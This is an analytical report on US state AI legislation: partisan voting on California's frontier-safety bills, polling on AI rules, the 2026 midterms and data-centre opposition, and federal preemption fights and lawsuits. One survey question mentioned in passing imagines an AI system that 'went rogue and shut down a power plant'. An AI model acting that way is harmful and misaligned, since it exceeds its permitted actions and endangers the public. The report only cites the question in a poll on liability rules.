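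Some states introduced more AI bills partly because their legislatures were better staffed. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compares the number of AI bills in each state in 2023 and 2024 with how professional its legislature was, measured by members' pay, staff numbers and session length. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans two, while Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Full-time legislatures introduce more bills on most subjects, so a high number of AI bills does not necessarily show a special interest in AI. Texas was an exception, ranking 24th of the 43 states compared for professionalism but seventh for AI bills.

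States that Donald Trump won in 2024 and states he lost have enacted AI laws at almost the same rate, an average of about 4.4 per state. The Consumer Federation of America, which opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI, wanted to rebut the claim that big Democratic states dominate AI lawmaking. It reported in *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) that 62 per cent of the 219 AI laws signed by mid-August 2025 came from states Trump had won, but those 31 states are also 62 per cent of all states.

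The states Trump won considered an average of 14 AI bills each and passed 30 per cent of them. The other 19 states considered an average of 32 each and passed 13 per cent. The count stopped before California's governor had signed most of the year's bills, including SB 53, so it understates what Democratic states enacted in 2025.

When Brennen made his count in July 2026, 14 of the 23 states with Republican trifectas (61 per cent) and 11 of the 16 with Democratic ones (69 per cent) had enacted AI laws that year. Three of the Republican states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years. California, a Democratic trifecta, had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026, but Brennen wrote that it was widely expected to do so before the end of the year. Leaving out the three Republican states and counting California as having enacted one would raise the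 figures to 70 per cent and 75 per cent, a difference of about one state.

By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, down from 39 by July 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain the drop, though the drop occurred in states of both parties. He also found the parties taking up more of the same topics. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington both restricted how health insurers use AI, and Republican Nebraska and Democratic Connecticut both passed laws on prices that AI adjusts automatically.

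Only 31 per cent of the 2026 state AI laws had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025. Even on the same topic, legislators disagreed about details. For instance, Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision.

Counts of state AI laws also mix laws that regulate companies with laws that don't. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, set rules for private companies that develop or use AI. More dealt with deepfakes (82 laws), government use and study committees (85) or education (46), with some laws counted under more than one heading. Hayden concludes that the states largely agree, and a few of the 12 states that regulate companies are Republican. But states can agree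 on punishing people who make sexual deepfakes and still disagree on what AI developers must do.

In a newer study, *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI and used a language model, with human checks, to sort them by purpose. They classed 61.7 per cent as regulatory, while about a quarter only created task forces, studies or reports. These results are compatible with the earlier study's, though they seem to show much more regulation, because Langehennig and Roney counted bills, most of which never become law, and a bill can be regulatory without putting any duty on an AI company. Their published figures do not divide the bills by party.

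The same difference in scope explains why Winters and Weiland found 219 laws in under eight months of 2025, while Hayden found 276 in three years. Winters and Weiland's database included almost anything that mentioned AI. They note that another tracker, limited to general rules for private organisations, listed only 56 bills in 2025, six of which had passed by July.

### Votes on frontier-safety bills

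Few legislators have voted on frontier safety. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, found about a dozen AI safety bills in nine states in 2025, out of 1,102 bills on AI. It also counted 33 broad consumer-protection bills and 320 on deepfakes.

California has the best record of how the parties voted. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) name every Assembly member who voted for SB 1047 and SB 53. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of SB 53, does the same for the first Senate vote on that bill. Matching the names to parties gives these results:

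| Bill and vote | Yes–no | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16 | 46 of 62 | 2 of 17 |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 55 of 60 | 4 of 20 |

The table gives yes votes as a share of each party's seats because a California bill needs a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Some press reports give lower totals than the official record, which includes votes that Assembly members add after the result is clear. The day after the Assembly voted on SB 1047, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the result as 41 to 9.

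SB 1047 divided the parties sharply, but 16 Democrats did not vote for it. At least one of them must have voted no, because 16 legislators voted against the bill and only 15 Republicans had not voted for it. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records no votes against the bill in any Senate committee that spring, so opposition had grown as it advanced.

SB 53, a milder bill built around disclosure, won more support from both parties in the Assembly than the 2024 bill had. Republican support rose from 12 to 20 per cent of the party's seats and Democratic support from 74 to 92 per cent, so the gap between the parties widened from 62 to 72 points. A few more Republicans backed the softer policy tool, as the Illinois case would suggest, but most of the new support came from Democrats who had not backed the 2024 bill.

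The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May 2025 came before the bill included a duty to publish safety plans. At that point it only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener, its sponsor, added the duty in July. The Senate approved the amended bill in September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Only three senators, all Democrats, had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier version. Most of the eight were probably Republicans.

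Frontier bills in other states provide less evidence about individual legislators. Democrats held both chambers in New York and Illinois, so neither state's frontier law needed Republican votes to pass. Utah's HB 286 never reached a floor vote, but the 8–0 committee vote for it shows that some Republicans were willing to support duties much like those in SB 53, at least before the White House publicly attacked the bill. A committee vote commits a legislator to little, though, since the full House can still change the bill or drop it.

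On this evidence, frontier safety divides the parties more than chatbots or deepfakes do. Florida's Republican-led Senate passed its chatbot bill 37 to 1, and Utah's House passed one 68 to 1. Only a fifth of Republicans in California's Assembly voted for SB 53, the state's frontier safety bill. Thirty-eight states had passed deepfake laws by the end of 2025, including many run by Republicans.

Frontier safety does not seem more divisive than algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's insurance bill passed on a straight party-line vote, and Texas Republicans removed most of the discrimination duties from their own AI bill. Frontier bills address dangers that neither party has traditionally treated as its own issue, which should make agreement easier by Jacobson and colleagues' reasoning, but they also put duties on private companies, which should make it harder.

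The comparison relies heavily on California, where Republicans are a small minority and may oppose most new business regulations. A floor vote in a chamber with a Republican majority would be a better test, and HB 286 would have provided one if Utah's House had voted on it.

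## What voters and officials think: surveys, experiments and the 2026 elections

Republican voters support AI safety rules much more than the Republican legislators who voted on California's frontier bills did. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 71 per cent of California's Democrats and 44 per cent of its Republicans favoured SB 1047, while 33 per cent of Republicans opposed it. The next month, only 12 per cent of the Assembly's Republicans voted for the bill. The parties' voters were 27 points apart, less than half the gap between their Assembly members.

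The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, taken while Anthropic was lobbying for amendments to SB 1047, put Republican support for the bill at 57 per cent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, though its question did give arguments from both sides. Another survey that summer described the bill differently and found likely voters against it by 46 per cent to 28. Few voters can have known much about the bill, so they were mostly reacting to the pollster's summary. The best guide is probably the poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, which found strong support in both parties.

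### Support for AI rules by party

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Democrats used to be less worried than Republicans, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Several national polls in 2026 asked about AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount. The polling company Verasight asked how much regulation AI needs in *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), and about specific duties for developers in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*,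 the AI Policy Institute asked about formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release.

| Poll in 2026 | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Verasight, April, 2,840 voters | Government should regulate AI significantly | 65% | 54% |
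| AI Policy Institute, June | Government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| Verasight, June, 1,690 adults | Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 90% | 88% |
| Same poll | Independent experts must review those systems | 91% | 87% |
| Same poll | Government may block the release of a system that poses a risk | 83% | 80% |

A majority of Republicans favoured regulation in every row, but the gap between the parties ranged from 2 points to 24. The largest gap was on a question that partly required respondents to judge the Trump administration. Some Republicans who want stricter rules may not have wanted to say that their own side had done too little. Verasight's June figures may overstate how firm the agreement is, because people readily agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody argues against it.

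Primary voters, whom politicians have most reason to fear, are keener on regulation than other people. In the April poll, 71 per cent of those who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation. Verasight adds that Democratic primary voters were especially keen, so Republican politicians probably face less of this pressure.

Surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023 show a similar pattern. Officials in both parties expected AI to bring more surveillance and misinformation, and they differed more over policy than over AI's likely effects. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, and both preceded SB 1047. In the survey of state legislators from 2021 and 2022, the parties were also closer on the risks than on formal regulation.

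Support also depends on what a rule is for. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans which reasons would justify adjusting an AI system's answers. Accuracy and safety had the most support. Reducing bias and promoting a better vision of society had less, and political ideology mattered more for promoting a better vision of society. This fits the early roll calls in state legislatures, where party mattered most on consumer-protection bills.

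### Voters in red and blue states

A few surveys have tested for the predicted split between states as well as parties. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) grouped respondents by how strongly their area leans towards one party. It gave them a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking their views. Majorities in very red and very blue places supported every proposal, including rules for software that makes decisions in banking and health care. The widest agreement reported by the University of Maryland, where the programme is based, was on an international ban on autonomous weapons, which 71 per cent in very red states and 76 per cent in very blue ones supported. The survey did not cover frontier models.

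Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to that subject. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, with large samples in Michigan and five states that Trump won easily: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Nationally, 70 per cent wanted major fines for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Both harms are close to those that SB 1047 covered. Support for fines in the five red states was mostly a little above the national average.

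The institute campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws, and its report predicts electoral trouble for politicians who side with the industry. Toscano and Stone say they tried to write neutral questions, and that some respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. Those complaints are mildly reassuring, but people who volunteer comments are rarely typical of a sample. Fines after a disaster are also easier to support than rules that every developer must follow beforehand.

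### Preemption

In polls, more Republicans oppose preemption than support it, but the margins are smaller than among Democrats. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57 per cent opposed adding preemption to the annual defence bill and 19 per cent supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43 per cent to 25, with 32 per cent unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70 to 14. Earlier that year, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that Republicans opposed the ten-year moratorium in the budget bill by 50 per cent to 31.

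Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also campaigned against the moratorium, as did many of the opponents who commission polls on this subject. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide majorities against preemption in one Republican-held and one Democratic-held district, and its headline makes the group's own opposition clear. Answers to questions about adding preemption to a defence or budget bill may also reflect dislike of that tactic.

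In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent of respondents wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead on AI, though a person can want Congress to lead and still object to overriding state laws before Congress has replaced them. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73 per cent wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. A federal minimum that states could exceed would suit most of these people better than either a moratorium or fifty separate sets of state rules.

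### What happens when a policy gets a political label

Nearly all these polls described a rule without saying who had proposed it, so they can't show how Republicans would react after learning that it came from California. Political scientists study this with party-cue experiments. They divide a sample at random, tell one group that a party or politician backs a policy, and describe the same policy to the other group without the name. Because chance decides who sees the name, any difference in support too large to be sampling error must come from the name.

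Researchers could test the prediction about California by asking people about a rule, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and telling half of them that California had already passed it. No published experiment appears to have done this for an AI rule. In the closest example, a June 2026 survey, Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and told half the respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

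| | Sanders not named | Sanders named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% | −5 points |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% | −11 points |

If about a third of the sample was Republican, fewer than 300 Republicans saw each version, and the margin of error on their 11-point drop is roughly nine points. The effect is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points.

A state's name might reduce Republican support less than Sanders's did, since few people are as closely identified with one side of American politics. But a plan to give the public half of every AI company already looks left-wing, so Republicans learned little from his name. They might learn more from a California label on a routine-looking rule about safety plans. An 11-point drop would still leave more than three-quarters of Republicans in favour of publishing safety tests, but it would turn their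 narrow majority for "significant regulation" into a minority.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that opposition from people's own party can matter as much as support from the other party. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the two parties' positions on an imaginary free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people read that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it, and these people were also more likely to seek further information. A public attack from the White House could therefore turn Republicans against an AI safety law written by a Republican, such as Doug Fiefia's in Utah, even without California's involvement.

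In an experiment, Toscano and Stone described a candidate for Congress and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. The candidate supported making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data-centre power. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump's vote share was highest, even among Republican-leaning voters. In blue states, Republican-leaning voters favoured Republicans who supported such limits.

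That last result is the opposite of what the haven theory predicts, since red-state Republicans defended state regulation more firmly than blue-state ones. A plausible reason is that limiting state regulation would protect Republicans in California or New York from laws written by Democrats. But Toscano and Stone compared red and blue states only after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from those elsewhere. The comparison also splits the sample into 36 groups, which average about 170 people each and are probably far smaller in blue states. Toscano and Stone also warn that people are poor judges of how an issue will change their vote.

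Another experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested political messages about AI that named no party or politician. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

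Respondents could then choose to sign a real petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign, and the statements in general reduced support for the more extreme petitions. The pessimistic message had more effect on people who started out hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic one on those who were worried, so opinions moved closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why parties have not fought harder over AI. However, the statements were about jobs and wages rather than catastrophes, and they came from an unnamed politician, which gave respondents no reason to side with their party.

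Other researchers expect views on AI to split along party lines eventually. According to PsyPost, one study found that party affiliation already tends to predict people's views on regulating technology, which ambitious politicians could easily exploit. The researchers expect AI to become part of existing arguments about markets, unions and corporate power. This prediction fits the Sanders result better than Battiston and colleagues' findings do, but both can be right if opinions converge only while the parties stay quiet.

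### Changes since Trump's return to office

Some party differences have grown since the 2024 election. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed ahead. It suggests that people may be more comfortable with AI when their own party holds power in Washington. Pew's 2025 results fit this idea, since 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. OpenAI's reputation score also fits, as it was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026).

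Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards on its model. By then, the public dispute had evidently not made the company especially popular with Democrats or unpopular with Republicans.

*As the US Midterms Approach*, a March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, argued that Trump's moves against state AI laws had drawn clear lines between the parties. Voters were less aware of those lines. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, AI regulation produced the smallest partisan gap. That gap was still 65 points, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. The gap on whether government had done too little was 24 points, so naming two party leaders probably made people answer more as partisans.

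Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In June 2026, Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* found that at least half of each party's supporters were unsure which party's approach they preferred. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23 per cent of respondents trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 per cent trusted Republicans more. If voters had come to see safety as a Democratic cause, as the prediction's fourth step requires, at least Democrats should have known which party's approach they preferred.

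### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues report that they also won six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30 and their first majority of governors since 2011.

Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give a narrower account of the same poll, in which 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. On that account, the poll measured attitudes to data centres and is poor evidence of a mandate for rules on frontier models. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners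 in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one.

Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting them, including an outright construction ban in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine, survey researchers report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). Their August poll of 1,000 adults found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. A July poll reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* asked about sites within three miles of home and found less opposition, at 53 per cent of Harris voters and 33 per cent of Trump voters.

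In Texas, this quickly changed what Republicans offered. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the future "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits, though the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause in name only, promised a moratorium and won. Texas had invited companies fleeing Californian regulation, but its next governor wants to stop them building there, for reasons unrelated to the safety of their models.

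It is disputed whether any of this decided votes. The researchers in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 per cent to 25, and that opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after they adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. The raw lead is weak evidence because Democrats were about one and a half times as likely as Republicans to oppose data centres, so opponents would lean Democratic even if the issue had changed no votes. The adjusted result is better evidence, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres.

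CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That is probably right for Congress as a whole, but the issue may have mattered more in a close race such as Ohio's for the Senate, where Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres. Republican strategists had called the issue an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

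Campaign groups spent heavily on AI. Leading the Future, the industry's main group, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups supported Democrats and Republicans. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rejected industry-backed candidates, and Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. However, a group's win rate is a weak test of its message because it depends on which candidates the group picked, and Republicans did poorly in 2026 whatever they said about AI.

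Catastrophic risk was at most a small part of voters' concerns. In the August survey, 28 per cent of those asked about their opposition to data centres mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs, since 78 per cent in Verasight's April poll expected AI to increase unemployment. Children's safety is a separate concern. About 80 per cent in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm to children. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with a data-centre moratorium and a chatbot law, without addressing frontier safety.

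## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

While California was still debating SB 1047 in 2024, Dean Ball and two co-authors drafted a federal bill to stop any state from passing a similar bill. Over the next two years, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of their proposals. These attempts test the claims that strict laws in a few states provoke a federal reaction that removes safety rules everywhere, and that the fight over preemption follows party lines.

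Ball's draft fits the first claim, because he and his co-authors presented it as an answer to SB 1047. It would have overridden state laws that they saw as bans on open research and publishing, according to the newsletter From the New World. It also presumed that anyone who misused a model was responsible for the harm, unless they could show that the model itself had failed. States could still have regulated fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in fields such as medicine. The draft left those laws alone partly because established industries would have fought to keep them. Later proposals in Congress drew a similar line between building a model and using it.

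### What Congress, a president and the courts can do

Federal law is supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules on almost any interstate business. It has done so expressly for airline prices and car emissions, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes. A federal statute can also displace state law by implication, for example when a company can't obey both. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so state frontier AI laws have little federal law to conflict with.

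An executive order only instructs federal agencies, which can override state law only with powers that Congress gave them. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, told MS NOW that a president also has no independent authority to punish states for their AI laws (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*). A president can still make such laws harder to defend by suing over them, threatening grants or pressuring legislators.

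Courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, but somebody has to sue, and each case deals with one law. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom argues that litigation alone therefore can't stop states from regulating AI.

The Constitution also limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. Judges have long inferred this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A state may not favour its own companies over those from other states. Even a law that treats everyone alike can fail if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. California's frontier law applies equally to developers in Austin and San Francisco, so a challenger would probably have to show an excessive burden.

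Challenging a state AI law in court because it burdens out-of-state developers would be difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. Publishing a safety plan is probably less of a burden for a frontier developer than rebuilding barns is for a pig farmer. A challenge would be stronger if two states' laws contradicted each other.

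### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the attempt to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. The House passed one version. The Senate's version would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI rules, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved to delete the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because talks on a weaker version had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for deletion. But Republicans could not find a majority for the moratorium even though they controlled the Senate.

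The moratorium offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so it comes closest to the reaction that the first claim predicts. But strict frontier laws were not its main cause. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 did not yet require safety plans, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act only after the House had approved the moratorium. States had introduced AI bills on many other subjects. Butler traces the industry's complaints about a patchwork to California's 2020 ballot initiative on privacy.

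Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, summed up the main objection to the moratorium: "you can't preempt something with nothing".

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days, and gave Colorado's discrimination law as an example of the problem. States with onerous laws would lose part of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The money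 at risk was for purposes other than building networks. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also asked other agencies to consider withholding grants.

The order also asked White House advisers to propose a national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. These exceptions formally applied only to the proposed law, not to the lawsuits. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration would not target child-safety laws, but this assurance did not protect Utah's HB 286.

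The agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026, but the Washington Legal Foundation found in late June that the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the funding conditions. The missing list also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to use it when considering a national disclosure standard. States therefore spent months not knowing which of their laws could cost them funding.

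On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for a national AI law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out that the framework itself imposes no obligations and preempts nothing. The framework asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed creating a new AI regulator. Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026) reports that in return it offered protections covering children, household energy costs and unauthorised AI copies of people's voices. None of these protections would replace a state frontier-safety law. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that Republican leaders hoped to win votes by attaching preemption to a package of child-safety bills.

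The administration was less hostile to federal safety rules than to state ones. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, a stricter rule than any in the state frontier laws. In early June, Trump settled for voluntary reviews.

### Colorado and the lawsuits

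Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would violate its right to free speech by forcing it to change the answers of its model, Grok, to suit the state's views on fairness. It also argued that the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

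The government's complaint relied on equal protection, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes. The government objected that the law pushed companies to take race and sex into account, and exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. This argument also made it easy to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal-protection lawsuit that the attorney general certifies as important. Neither the argument nor the right to join would help the government much against a frontier-safety law, because such a law doesn't ask companies to treat groups of people differently.

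On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request to pause enforcement, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. By mid-November 2026 no judge had ruled on whether the law was constitutional. The docket supports neither of two conflicting reports of the outcome. The Washington Legal Foundation wrote that the task force had won its first case and that the court had "fully blocked enforcement". Broadband Breakfast wrote the same month that the administration's preemption push had stalled in the courts.

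The pause is unusually broad because it also covers any replacement law Colorado passed in the same session. xAI doesn't have to ask for an injunction until 28 days after the state finishes writing its regulations. Colorado can't penalise anything companies do before the court rules on that request, or in the two weeks afterwards.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement on 14 May. It dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programmes (Tech Times, *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect*, 2026). Companies must instead tell people when software has contributed to a decision against them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the law's regulations for 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

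Federal pressure was one reason for the change (National Law Review, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026), but Colorado politicians had their own doubts about the old law. Legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026. A working group convened by Polis published a narrower version on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. The replacement passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, so most members of both parties voted for it. If legislators had been satisfied with the old law, the state would probably have defended it in court for longer.

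The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, entered the dispute late. The executive order had asked it to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful AI answers conflict with the federal ban on deception. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already repealed the law the commission had in mind (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A policy statement doesn't bind a court, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the commission that it has no power to preempt state law. The commission's theory also wouldn't apply to frontier laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't alter a model's answers.

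The Justice Department's second known step in court concerned a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. One member of the state House voted against the ban and nobody in the Senate did, according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). xAI sued in July, and in August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give an opinion without joining the case. The department took no position on whether to block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, but objected that the ban made no exception for consenting adults and went further than federal law.

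On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He didn't say whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed, and xAI appealed, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records.

The lawsuit most dangerous to frontier-safety laws comes from a private company, xAI. It is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the state may not compel it to speak. If the appeals court applied strict scrutiny, almost any disclosure duty could be at risk, including those in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the lower court used an intermediate test and refused to block AB 2013, while California wants a more lenient test. Even the intermediate test would give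 companies a firmer basis for challenging future laws in court and delaying them.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges sounded sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November. They mentioned earlier decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the judges had not published a ruling by 28 November. Free-speech rights limit Congress as well as the states, so a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger a federal transparency law.

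### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

The first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on 4 June 2026. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more House members from each party. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while leaving their laws on the use of AI in place.

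Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on labelling AI content.

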